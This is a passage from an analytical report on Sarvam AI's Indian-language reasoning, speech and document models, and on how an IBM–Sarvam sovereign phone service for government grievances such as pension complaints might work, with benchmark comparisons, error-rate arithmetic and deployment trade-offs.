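At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights would take 52.5 gigabytes. Sarvam's 4-bit file for the November version is 65 gigabytes because such formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that that version fits on a single Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

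These figures cover only the weights. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people calling at once. Sarvam 105B compresses this memory using a method called multi-head latent attention. On the 96-gigabyte card, about 31 gigabytes would remain for all active conversations to share. That is plenty for a demonstration in Lucknow, but a state helpline would need more cards.

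IBM's rule of thumb for its watsonx.ai product gives a much larger figure, about 316 gigabytes for the 105B model with a full context window. The rule leaves a wide margin and doesn't assume 4-bit weights. Compressing the weights to 4 bits rounds every value, which can change the model's answers, and it may do more damage in languages the model learned from less text. A department that plans to save money this way should test the compressed version in each language it will serve.

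### Training the reasoning models

Sarvam trained both models in India, on chips that the IndiaAI Mission subsidised. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Sarvam 30B was pre-trained on 16 trillion tokens and Sarvam 105B on 12 trillion. The training data contained code, web pages, mathematics, specialist material and multilingual text, and Sarvam generated some of it with other models.

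In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. Sarvam found most public collections too easy and repetitive, so it wrote or generated harder prompts. It also added examples of harmful requests, including some specific to India, with suitable responses.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning in the better ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the software can check the answer or run the program. For open-ended tasks, it scores the answer against criteria such as whether it followed the instructions. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, there are no better ones to reinforce, so Sarvam dropped tasks that were too easy or too hard and had the model make more attempts at those near the limit of its ability.

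At a conference in July, Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar put the computing cost of three models at about $20 million or slightly less, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026). That is very little by the standards of the largest AI companies.

The February models' training data ends in June 2025. If the state changed the rules for a pension after that, the models' answers would not reflect the change unless the application supplied the new rules along with the question.

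### How well the reasoning models perform

Sarvam and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis reached different conclusions about the first version of 105B. The table compares 105B with two open-weight models of similar size, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. MMLU Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In Tau2, a model acts as a customer service agent, following a company's policy and using its software while talking to a simulated customer. The Intelligence Index combines several tests.

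| Model | MMLU Pro, reported by Sarvam | Tau2, reported by Sarvam | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 18 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81.4 | 53.2 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.8 | 65.8 | 33 |

Sarvam's model is ahead of both rivals on Sarvam's two measures, slightly in some cases and clearly in others, but behind both on the independent index. Sarvam's own results were more mixed than these two columns show. In the same report, its model scored 45.0 on a test of repairing real software, against 57.6 for GLM-4.5-Air. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) found that 105B was relatively good at some agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, and placed it ahead of GLM-4.5-Air on those, which supports Sarvam's Tau2 result. Sarvam 30B scored 12 on the index, well behind models of its size such as Qwen3 30B, which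 scored 22.

The most worrying independent result for a public service is the models' low scores on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. The test rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72. Both often guessed when they should have declined to answer.

Sarvam's report also contains a small error in Sarvam 30B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The table lists 80.0, but the text below it gives 88.3, which is the larger model's score. The company probably copied that number from the wrong paragraph.

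Sarvam ran a better-designed demonstration on JEE Main, India's engineering entrance examination. The exam paper was dated January 28, 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training. It answered 70 of 75 questions correctly on the first attempt. The model reads only text, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro first described the diagrams in words.

None of these tests measures Indian-language ability directly. To measure it, Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general conversation and 20 each for mathematics, coding, and science and engineering. It translated them into 22 languages, each in native script and in Latin letters, making 4,840 versions. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers from different models on fluency, use of the right language and script, length, and usefulness, which it judged against English reference answers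 written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Sarvam 105B won 90% of comparisons overall and 84% in the technical subjects.

Testing the Latin-letter versions was a good idea, since so many people type that way. But prompts translated from English may not resemble what people in India ask. A question about why a ration card shows the wrong number of children would probably be phrased differently from a translated question about Python. The results also depend on how well Gemini 3 judges Santali or Dogri, and Sarvam doesn't report comparing its judgments with native speakers'.

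The November upgrade raises another doubt about the 90%. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that in Sarvam's internal tests, the average on eight conversational benchmarks rose from 42.6 for the February version to 73.9 for the new one, and a score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. The two Indian-language tests measure different things, so a model could win 90% of comparisons on one and score 30.1 on the other. Still, Sarvam had described the February version as state of the art in Indian languages and later gave it a low score on its own test. Sarvam's product page for 105B now runs the November weights but still advertises the February results.

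Sarvam places the upgraded 105B in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's range of small, cheap models, and doesn't claim that it matches the best models of late 2026. On the eight conversational benchmarks, it scored 73.9, compared with 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Kanchwala attributes this comparison to an X user called Pratham, and according to the model card, the results come from internal testing.

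Sarvam's price list also suggests that the company sees a difference. Sarvam hosts other developers' models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and charges ₹950 per million output tokens for that model, 38 times the ₹25 it charges for 105B. It presumably expects some customers to have work that is worth the extra money. When it introduced two other foreign models in August, though, it warned that neither was tuned for Indian languages and recommended 105B for work in those languages.

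For simple conversations in Hindi or Tamil, a cheap model that handles the language well may be the sensible choice. A ministry could test this by having native speakers blind-grade answers from 105B and two or three leading models to the same few hundred real enquiries. No outside evaluator appears to have done this for the November version.

### Speech and documents

The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate, the number of words the model replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Saaras V3, the previous model, had a word error rate of about 19% on IndicVoices, a collection of Indian speech, according to Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3*.

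Some of those errors are harmless. If the correct transcript is मेरा फोन नंबर है followed by a phone number, and the model writes "phone" and "number" in English, a strict count gives two errors in five words, or 40%, although the meaning is identical. For V4, Sarvam therefore also reports a second measure, which uses a language model to judge whether a difference changes the meaning. This correction is reasonable, but it depends on that model's judgement, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

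Saaras V4 joins an audio encoder, which converts sound into numbers, to a language model with 3 billion parameters. It can produce five kinds of text from a recording: a normal transcript, a word-for-word transcript that includes filler words, a version with English words left in English, a version in Latin letters and an English translation. Business Standard's *Sarvam AI Saaras V4* (2026) reports the company's claim of the best performance on all 22 languages. Developers can give the model up to 50 names and technical terms to recognize, which should help with the names of villages and welfare schemes.

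Saaras can also identify which language is being spoken. In Sarvam's tests, it misidentified the language in 5.22% of cases across all 22 languages and 2.9% across the ten most widely spoken. A helpline could avoid most of these errors by having callers press a key for their language, since Saaras skips detection when the application specifies one.

Bulbul, which produces the spoken reply, covers fewer languages than Saaras. According to Sarvam AI's *Bulbul*, the latest version supports ten Indian languages and English, in more than 200 voices. A caller who speaks Santali could in principle be understood, but would hear the answer in another language. On its page about the IBM partnership, Sarvam promises phone calls in whatever language people "are most comfortable using", but with the current models, a complete spoken conversation is possible only in the languages Bulbul supports.

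Particle.news' *Sarvam AI Launches India‑Tuned Voice and Vision Models* reports that listeners comparing pairs of recordings in a blind third-party study across 11 languages preferred Bulbul V3, Sarvam's speech synthesis model, at telephone quality. Sarvam acknowledged that a model from the American company ElevenLabs was better overall at studio quality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sarvam AI Bets on Stability With Bulbul V3 Speech Model*. Telephone quality matters more for a helpline. But Sarvam now recommends V4 for new projects and set November 30 as the date for retiring V3 from its hosted voice agents, so the study covers a model that many customers have had to stop using.

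Speed also matters because callers notice even short delays. Sarvam says Saaras V4 produces its first text in under 150 milliseconds and Bulbul V4 Flash produces its first sound in under 250 milliseconds. The reasoning model has to run between these two steps. To save time, Sarvam offers a conversational variant of 105B that skips the intermediate reasoning steps, but this loses some of the benefit of a reasoning model.

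Sarvam Vision reads scanned and photographed documents, including handwriting and pages with more than one script. The July version, 1.5, can also extract labelled items, such as the date of birth on an application form, as separate fields. The first version scored 84.3% on olmOCR-Bench and 93.28% on OmniDocBench. Particle.news relayed reports that this version beat Gemini 3 Pro on Indian material.

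Those two scores are weak evidence of how well the model reads Indian documents, because olmOCR-Bench contains mainly English pages and OmniDocBench mainly Chinese and English ones. A revenue department would be more interested in how well it reads a water-damaged land record in Odia. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is from February, and Google has since released newer models.

### "Trained from scratch in India"

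Sarvam's claim to have trained its models from scratch is partly a response to earlier embarrassment over Sarvam-M, a 23.6-billion-parameter model it released in May 2025. According to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025), Sarvam built it by further training Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, a model that the French company Mistral had already trained.

Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, publicly called the launch embarrassing. He complained that India's best-funded AI start-up had produced an adapted Mistral model that attracted only 23 downloads in two days. Sarvam had disclosed the Mistral base and described the model as a stepping stone towards sovereign AI. Adapting an open model is a normal and economical way to add languages, and downloads in the first two days are a poor measure of quality. But the release didn't show that Sarvam could build a large model without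 starting from a foreign one.

Sarvam adapted Sarvam-M from an existing model, but there is fairly strong evidence that it trained 30B and 105B from scratch. An adapted model normally keeps the original's structure, and NVIDIA's page lists Sarvam-M's architecture as "Mistral-Small". Sarvam 105B has its own tokenizer and its own combination of layers and experts, which anyone can inspect in the published files. Artificial Analysis describes both newer models as pre-trained from scratch and trained entirely in India. It gave Sarvam-M a score of 8 on the index where the newer models scored 12 and 18, so Sarvam didn't lose performance by training from scratch. Kanchwala reports that the company is releasing training recipes with the November weights, which will help outsiders check how it trained the model.

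The claim doesn't cover everything Sarvam uses. The company built Sarvam-Translate from Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. It claims to have trained the language model in Saaras V4 from scratch, but doesn't claim this for the audio encoder. The chips came from Nvidia. Chinese laboratories published several of the methods, including the compressed attention in 105B, which DeepSeek introduced. Using published methods is ordinary research practice and doesn't give DeepSeek any control over the model.

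Training from scratch gives Sarvam some practical advantages. It chose the training text, so it can investigate why the model makes a particular mistake in Marathi. It can also train a successor even if foreign companies stop publishing their weights. These advantages matter less to an Indian department that only wants to run a model without asking permission, because it could do that with any downloaded model under a permissive licence, Indian or foreign.

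In November 2026 critics also objected that Token Factory, the service through which Sarvam hosts foreign models, departed from the company's original aim of building Indian ones. Kumar replied that many Indian businesses need fast responses and data that stays in the country, which global providers don't always offer. He said that Sarvam runs the service on chips it obtained without government support, and that the service didn't conflict with the long-term goal of training its own models.

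The reply is reasonable as a business argument, but it means a Sarvam contract no longer guarantees an Indian model. A department that cares where its models come from would have to name each one in the tender, including the translation model.

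## How a citizen's call or document would pass through the system

IBM and Sarvam have not published a design for the phone service they promise (IBM, 2026), so any step-by-step account must be reconstructed from their products and from similar services in India.

### A phone call, reconstructed

Suppose a widow in Uttar Pradesh hasn't received her pension for two months. She calls a state helpline from a basic mobile phone and explains the problem in Hindi. The table shows which component would probably handle each step and what the pension department would have to supply.

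| Step | Likely component | Supplied by the department |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the call | Telephone gateway, perhaps with Sarvam's Samvaad | Phone number, lines, telecom contract |
| Transcribe the speech | Sarvam's Saaras | Names of local places and schemes |
| Identify the caller | The department's own check | Registered phone numbers and personal details |
| Understand the request | Sarvam 105B | List of services, current rules |
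| Look up the record | Department software, with access controls in IBM's Sovereign Core | Pension database and a connection to it |
| Act or hand over | The department's case system | Decision rules, officials |
| Speak the reply | Sarvam 105B and Bulbul | Approved wording |
| Store the log | Sovereign Core | Storage, rules on access and deletion |

The call arrives over a telecom company's network, which is outside the sovereign boundary, and a gateway converts it into digital audio. IBM and Sarvam didn't mention telephone equipment in their announcement, but Sarvam's conversation platform, Samvaad, works with basic phones, according to Sarvam AI's *NHA reached 1.4 million citizens to drive scheme awareness*. Samvaad could pass audio and text between the caller and the models.

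A small program has to detect when the caller has finished speaking. If it waits too long, she hears silence, and if it reacts too quickly, it interrupts her while she looks for her pension number. *IndicFDB* (2026), a test of seven voice agents in ten languages spoken in India, found that commercial systems tended to be either fast or good at handling pauses. None combined the speed of human conversation with good handling of pauses and good answers.

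Saaras then transcribes her words. According to the Press Information Bureau, it accepts audio sampled 8,000 times a second, the usual rate for phone lines. Phone audio lacks the high frequencies that help listeners tell an "s" from an "f", so names are harder to recognise than in a studio recording.

Next, the application has to establish who she is. Her phone number isn't enough, because families share phones and fraudsters can fake a caller's number. The application could text a code to the number on her pension record and ask her to type it on the keypad. IBM's identity software controls which staff can log in to Sovereign Core, but neither company has explained how the service would identify callers.

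Sarvam 105B turns a remark like "my money hasn't come since the month before last" into data that ordinary software can use, such as the scheme, the problem and the missing months. The application uses this data to query the pension database, and should have access only to the record of the person it has identified. Connecting to the database could be the slowest part of the project if the records are in an old system or in spreadsheets at district offices.

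Suppose the record shows that the bank rejected the payments because her account was dormant. The application can give her this reason, register a complaint and text her the complaint number. It shouldn't change her bank details based only on a phone call, so an official would do that after checking her documents. Sarvam 105B generates the reply, Bulbul converts it to speech, and the platform logs the exchange.

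Some evidence supports using separate models for speech and reasoning. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compared this design with single models that process speech directly, on tasks that required software tools. The separate models did better in all six Indian languages tested, although none of the strongest combinations used Sarvam's models. Separate models also produce a transcript, which staff can read when they investigate a mistake.

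### A scanned application form

A form goes through fewer steps than a call. A clerk or applicant uploads a scan, and Sarvam Vision extracts the fields. The department's software checks whether the values are possible and match existing records. An official compares doubtful fields with the original image, and the case system stores the approved values with the scan.

Software can catch some errors using fixed rules, without AI. For example, the last digit of an Aadhaar identity number is calculated from the others, so software can detect any single misread digit, though it can't check a surname this way.

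Even with a good document-reading model, people would still need to check for errors. If the model reads each of a form's 12 fields correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 78% of forms will be completely correct. An office that receives 10,000 forms a day would have about 2,150 with at least one error. Spending a minute checking each form would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the forms to which the software assigns low confidence scores would take much less time, but would miss errors in forms with high scores.

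The department can hold a form overnight if something looks wrong. A caller is waiting for an answer.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the phone system gets the essential words right in 95% of calls, identifies the caller correctly in 95%, understands the request in 97%, and finds the right record and takes the right action in 98%. These rates are illustrative assumptions. If the steps fail independently, the proportion of calls that succeed is:

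0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.858

About 86% of calls succeed, and in a million calls about 142,000 people need rescuing.

Assuming that the steps fail independently makes only a moderate difference. A bad line might cause several steps to fail in the same call, leaving more of the other calls unaffected. The share of calls that succeed would range from 85% if failures never overlapped to 95% if they overlapped as much as possible.

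The assumed rates for the individual steps matter more and may be optimistic. In *τ-Multilingual* (2026), a test of voice agents in several languages, task completion was only 44.1% in telecoms, the hardest subject area. Completion rates were 17 to 41 percentage points lower for voice systems than for text systems, depending on the language, though the two groups also used different models. Task completion in Hindi was not significantly worse than in English, which is encouraging for a first pilot in Uttar Pradesh.

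*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes the closest Indian test, a phone service that enrols mothers in a health programme. The non-profit ARMMAN is piloting the service with low-income, Hindi-speaking women in rural Maharashtra. One language model extracts answers from the call transcript, fixed rules check them and choose the next question, and a second language model words that question.

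The researchers tested the design on 960 simulated calls assembled from 380 recordings by five women. The recordings included background noise, distant microphones, and fast and slow speech. With Saaras V3 transcribing the calls, the median language model filled in 90.7% of form fields correctly, typically 7.7 percentage points less than with perfect transcripts. The team chose ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which had a median of 91.8%, for its service, although Saaras was about 20% cheaper. Sarvam has since replaced V3.

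With 90.7% of fields correct, only about 38% of ten-field forms would be completely correct if errors were independent. The share would be higher if errors clustered in particular calls. The test was easier than real calls in one respect, because the speakers read complete answers from a script, whereas callers correct themselves or answer a different question.

Some failures are obvious, as when the software can't find a record or the caller asks for a person, but in others the call seems to have succeeded. If the widow's helpline missed a third of its failures, the caller in about 47,000 of every million calls would hang up with a wrong answer or an incorrect complaint on file, and might not find out for weeks.

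### How many calls at once

A state helpline that takes 100,000 four-minute calls over a ten-hour day handles an average of 667 calls at once. If callers phoned independently, random variation would usually move that number by no more than about 50, but predictable peaks can add far more. If calls arrived at twice the average rate on the morning after a missed pension payment, the system would need capacity for about 1,330 calls at once.

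The language model works for only part of each call. If a 240-second call has eight exchanges and the model spends two seconds on each, it is busy for 16 seconds. Across all calls, it would be producing about 44 replies at once on average and 89 during the peak. The department therefore needs many more phone lines than the number of replies the model must produce at once, although the hardware also has to keep track of every open conversation.

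Sarvam's largest published campaign was a pilot for the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance. Sarvam's voice agents made 2.57 million call attempts in six days and reached 1.4 million people, with an average conversation of 45 seconds. That comes to about 175,000 minutes of conversation a day, less than half of the helpline's 400,000. The agents were also making the calls, so the operator could spread them out, whereas a helpline has to handle calls whenever people phone.

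The helpline would also need staff, because at the assumed error rates about 14,200 callers a day would need help from a person. If officials spend six minutes on each, an average of 142 would be on the phone at any time, and more would be needed to cover breaks and busy periods. Having officials answer every call would take 667 of them, so the service could still save a lot of labour, though the remaining staff would handle the most difficult calls all day.

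### Misheard names and unfamiliar dialects

Voice systems have particular trouble with names and numbers. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined telecom and retail conversations and found frequent errors in customer names, phone numbers, order numbers and email addresses. The errors led to repeated questions and avoidable transfers to staff. The system couldn't recover even when some customers carefully spelled out their names, so asking a third time is a poor safeguard.

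Fixed rules work better for some errors. In the FormBharo tests, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted answers correctly from perfect transcripts in only 96% of turns, but the final forms had no errors because all its mistakes were numbers in the wrong format, which the rules converted. Someone has to write and maintain such rules for every form, and they can't correct a wrong name, such as Sunita in place of Sumita.

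Reading answers back to callers would help the system get names right. FormBharo's designers told the model not to repeat callers' answers, which keeps calls short but removes a chance to correct mistakes. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that a large deployment would need ways to confirm or correct information.

Reading details back to callers would add little to the system's load. If it takes ten seconds and lets callers fix four out of five transcription failures, transcription would succeed 99% of the time instead of 95%. Failed calls would fall from 142,000 to 106,000 per million, while the average number of simultaneous calls would rise from 667 to 694. A department should almost certainly read back names, villages and the complaint itself.

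Callers could type numbers on the keypad instead of speaking. Field studies of older systems have produced mixed results on how well this suits people who can't read. In one that Dalmia and colleagues cite, users preferred the keypad to poor speech recognition. In another, people completed more tasks by speaking, whether or not they could read well. It would be sensible to offer both speech and keypad input.

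Dialects and background conversation cause errors that are harder to spot. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested ten systems on 10,934 voice queries from farmers and agricultural advisers. Some systems turned *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village), a real word that an official reading the transcript may have no reason to doubt.

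The accuracy of Sarvam's speech recognition varied by language. A model older than Saaras V4 got 28.7% of words wrong in Hindi recordings from Bihar, compared with 16.2% for the best system, but was within a percentage point of the best in Odia. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) separately reports error rates for Saaras V3 of 14.5% in Hindi and 57.3% in Konkani, though the Konkani test had only 11 minutes of audio. A successful Hindi pilot would be little evidence of how well the service would work in Goa, where many people speak Konkani.

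Other people's voices were the most common audio problem in the farm recordings. Software that isolates the main speaker's voice reduced a Google model's Hindi error rate from 88.3% to 30.0%. The software adds a processing step, and made little difference where few recordings had more than one speaker.

A department can find dialect problems by comparing districts. If callers in one district hang up or ask for a person twice as often as the state average, staff should listen to some of their calls. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir et al., 2026) divides telephone speech in 15 languages into 139 regional clusters, which is much more useful for finding dialect problems than one score per language.

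### Invented rules and mistaken identity

The widow might ask whether she would lose her pension if she remarried. Sarvam 105B often answers even when it lacks the information, so it could make up a rule or repeat an outdated one. A safer application finds the relevant passage in the department's current rules and gives it to the model with the question. If it finds none, it transfers the call to an official. For amounts, deadlines and eligibility, it can use sentences that officials have approved. These safeguards require staff to keep the rules up to date, and they send more calls to officials.

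Callers usually can't tell when a rule they hear is invented, so the department has to look for such errors itself. Officials could check 400 randomly chosen calls a month. If they found errors in 3%, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 5%. At ten minutes a call, the review would take 67 hours a month.

AI could help choose calls for review but shouldn't set the official error rate. On one measure in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, human graders gave telecom conversations an average of 0.84, while two OpenAI models gave them about 0.48. A department that relied on the models' scores could spend months fixing the wrong problem.

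If two women in a village have the same name, the application might read one woman's bank details to the other and attach the caller's complaint to the wrong record. The caller may notice the mistake, but the other woman won't. The application should therefore require a code or a second personal detail before it reveals anything, and stop if more than one record matches.

A strict check will exclude some legitimate callers. FormBharo's form includes a question about whether each woman is calling from the number her clinic has, because often she may not be. The pension helpline could let people who fail the check register a complaint without telling them anything from a record, and an official could call them back.

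In FormBharo, the system ends the call if a caller can't give a valid answer to certain questions after several attempts. A grievance line should instead transfer the caller to an official and pass on the transcript, the details already collected and the reason for the transfer, so that she doesn't have to start again.

### What Sarvam's Aadhaar deployment shows

Sarvam already runs voice agents for UIDAI, the Aadhaar authority. The agreement began on March 18, 2025, for one year, with an option to extend it for another year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI partners with indigenous GenAI Company Sarvam AI to enhance user experience* (2025). Sarvam volunteers built the system with UIDAI's technology centre, and UIDAI owns it. The agents were to ask people about their enrolment, including whether anyone had overcharged them, and warn them of suspicious uses of their Aadhaar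 number. The ten initial languages included English but not Bengali.

The deployment is good evidence that Sarvam can run its models inside a government network with no outside connection. Sarvam installed them more than a year before IBM began selling Sovereign Core, so the deployment didn't test the combined product. Most of the announced tasks are also simpler than resolving a grievance. For example, sending a fraud alert is mainly a matter of delivering a message.

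Sarvam AI's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* gives the number of residents served as 4 crore (40 million) in one place and 4 to 6 crore in another. It doesn't define "served" or give the proportion of calls that failed, needed a person or solved a problem. It also describes one use as giving pensioners information about digital life certificates, which prove that they are still alive, but later claims that pensioners submit the certificates by voice. Submitting a certificate is a very different task from giving information about one, so a department that wants to offer voice submission should ask for a demonstration.

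UIDAI's complaint figures cover all of its work, so they can't show whether the voice agents helped. UIDAI received 6,227 complaints through the central grievance portal in July 2026 and took an average of 12 days to resolve them, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Of 1,422 online feedback responses, 519 marked the complaint as resolved.

Sarvam reported that average daily enrolments in the health insurance campaign's target states rose from 8,700 to 12,400, an increase of 42% over the previous 30 days. It acknowledges that this is a correlation. Without a comparison to similar districts that received no calls, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the voice agents rather than other publicity.

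### Complaints that officials close without a remedy

Citizens can already file complaints with the central government by voice. The Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS) is an online complaints portal that covers central ministries and the states. On May 30, 2026, the department that runs it launched Samadhan Didi, a chatbot that accepts speech in 22 languages. According to Tech Observer's *Centre launches Samadhan Didi voice chatbot for multilingual grievance filing*, the chatbot combines Bhashini, the government's language platform, with classification models trained on CPGRAMS data. It asks for missing details and chooses the ministry and category for each complaint.

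A human officer then handles the complaint, the minister Jitendra Singh told Parliament in a reply reported by ThePrint. Outlook Money's *CPGRAMS Grievance Redressal* describes AI as used only for this initial sorting, although IIT Kanpur had also added AI to the portal in 2023, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Dr Jitendra Singh launches the Intelligent Grievance Monitoring System (IGMS) 2.0* (2023). Samadhan Didi lets people register a grievance by voice, and IBM and Sarvam promise the much harder step of letting them resolve one.

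Officers have 21 days to resolve a complaint, and they took 13 days on average from January to mid-July. A dissatisfied complainant can appeal to a more senior authority, which has 30 days to decide. Better sorting saves time when a complaint would otherwise have gone to the wrong office, but it doesn't shorten the wait when an officer needs something from a bank or a district engineer.

A call centre phones people after officials have closed their complaints. In May it collected 32,283 responses about complaints to states and union territories, according to the Press Information Bureau's *CPGRAMS Monthly Report* (2026). Only 13,799 of these complaints, or 43%, counted as resolved, and 8,977 complainants were satisfied. The official satisfaction rate of 65% includes only the resolved cases, and the rate among everyone who responded was 28%.

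The Press Information Bureau's factsheet *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026) gives a satisfaction rate of 76% for the first half of the year but doesn't explain how officials calculated it. Respondents may not be typical, and people who are correctly refused a benefit may still be unhappy. Even so, it is hard to believe that 57% of closed complaints came from applicants who were treated well but disappointed by the outcome.

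In July, complainants filed 19,778 appeals while ministries closed 216,827 complaints, about one appeal for every 11 closures. According to *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026), Singh said in June that people often remained dissatisfied after officials formally disposed of their complaints, and he argued for combining AI with human judgement. Tech Observer's *CPGRAMS data* reported that a government analysis of 501,000 recurring complaints found persistent problems with farm payments, tax refunds and banking fraud.

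A convenient phone service could add to officials' workload. States had 213,190 complaints pending at the end of May, 24% more than in December, and they received slightly more that month than they closed. If easier access raised the number of complaints by 10%, states would receive about 8,600 more each month. Some would come from people who previously couldn't complain, which is a good reason to build the service and to hire more officers before it opens.

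The government plans to use AI to identify complaints that officials have transferred or closed without solving the problem. This is part of an upgrade called NextGen CPGRAMS, which was due on July 1, 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, but was still in development in August 2026. Andhra Pradesh has its own AI grievance system. Its chatbot had registered 23,100 complaints by September, according to Prokerala's *AI-powered PGRS makes grievance redressal process citizen-friendly, says Andhra govt* (2026). The state plans to collect feedback automatically after a complaint is closed.

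Feedback calls made by people are already affordable. In May, the CPGRAMS call centre collected 78,830 responses from people who had complained to central and state bodies. At an assumed three minutes each, that is about 3,900 hours of conversation, or a month's work for roughly 25 full-time staff. Sarvam's voice agents could make many of these calls for less, but the department should let complainants reopen a case during the call. It should also send disputed closures to an official who didn't handle the original complaint.

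## From pilot to working government service

IBM and Sarvam could demonstrate the widow's pension call to officials in an afternoon. Before pensioners could use the service, Uttar Pradesh would have to choose where to run it, work out which rules apply, buy it, find people to operate it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

### The Lucknow centre

The two companies plan to hold their demonstrations at the AI GovTech Innovation Center in Lucknow, which IBM opened on February 22, 2026, five months before it announced the partnership with Sarvam. IBM describes the centre as a place to design, validate and scale AI systems that other departments can copy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *IBM Expands GovTech Push in India With Lucknow AI Center*, the centre's staff will work with state departments to find uses for AI in improving services, automating administration and analysing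 data for decisions. Sarvam adds that departments can test systems there. IBM's opening announcement gives no budget, staff numbers or procedure for departments to take part.

IBM signed two memorandums of understanding with the state at the opening. Such memorandums normally record an intention to cooperate and don't commit anyone to buy anything. The first, with the Department of IT and Electronics, covers developing AI uses through the centre and preparing departments for them. The second covers an AI literacy programme for teachers and for students in grades 6 to 12. IBM names the state's Center for e-Governance as its partner for this programme, while MIT Sloan Management Review names the Directorate of School Education.

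Neither account names a project that the centre has produced. The closest is an air-quality project with the Airawat Research Foundation at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, but IBM agreed to it in July 2025, seven months before the centre opened. IIT Kanpur is nearby and could still help with a grievance project, since it added AI to the central complaints portal in 2023.

### How much a pilot can show

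Suppose a pilot handles 1,000 typical calls and officials check every one. That many calls is enough to estimate the overall success rate to within about two percentage points, but too few to reliably find rare, serious mistakes. If the system read one woman's bank details to another in one call out of 2,000, there would be a 61% chance that the pilot included no such case. On a helpline that takes 100,000 calls a day, the same mistake would happen about 50 times a day.

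Testers should therefore stage the dangerous cases, for example by having someone call about a pensioner who shares her name with a neighbour. The state could then open the service one district at a time. IBM and Sarvam have promised to help departments move from pilots to production, but they haven't published the results a pilot must achieve first.

### A state data centre or an approved cloud

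Most Indian states have their own data centre, built under a national programme that began in 2008. A state can instead rent from a cloud company that MeitY has approved, or "empanelled", for government work. Government auditors check the company's security and data centres, and the company must keep government data in India. The company doesn't have to be Indian-owned, and MeitY has approved American companies including Amazon and Microsoft.

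| | State data centre | Approved Indian cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to servers | State controls it | Cloud company controls it, under contract |
| Getting GPUs | State buys them and may need more power and cooling | State rents them, if the company has any free |
| Busy mornings | Capacity is fixed | State can rent more |
| Administrator accounts on Sovereign Core | State's staff or its contractor | State or cloud company, depending on the contract |
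| Link to the pension database | Often on the same network | Needs a secure connection |
| Ending the arrangement | State keeps the machines | State must move its data out and confirm deletion |

Power is a common obstacle in older buildings. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as many older server rooms allow for a whole rack. A pilot may avoid this problem because the compressed version of Sarvam 105B fits on one smaller card, but a statewide helpline could run into it.

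A cloud contract also has to specify how much downtime is acceptable. Availability of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If those hours fell during the working day, a helpline that takes 10,000 calls an hour would miss 36,000 calls. At 99.9%, it would miss about 7,200.

Renting is probably better for a pilot, because the state can stop paying if the pilot fails. For a permanent service, a state data centre gives more control, provided the state can staff it. A state could also keep the pension database in its own building and rent only the processors for the models, but then the text of each call would leave the building.

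### What is available from Yotta

Yotta would be a convenient host for Uttar Pradesh because one of its two data-centre parks is in Greater Noida, inside the state. The other is in Panvel, near Mumbai. IBM and Yotta published a plan to work together on May 7.

Most of the plan concerned a different IBM product, watsonx Orchestrate, which coordinates AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). IBM (2026) proposed to run it on Yotta's Shakti Cloud for work such as IT support, procurement and customer service. IBM and Yotta also said they "intend to bring" Sovereign Core to Shakti Cloud, but gave no date.

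On September 29 they announced the general availability of the Sovereign Agentic AI Platform. IBM mentions neither Sovereign Core nor Sarvam in its summary of that announcement. The platform is most likely the Orchestrate service planned in May. It may include Sovereign Core, but the word "sovereign" in its name doesn't establish that.

No one has publicly confirmed that a department can order Sovereign Core on Yotta's cloud, or announced that Sarvam's models are offered on this platform. A customer who rented GPUs from Yotta could still install Sarvam's open-weight language models, but would have to license the speech models from Sarvam.

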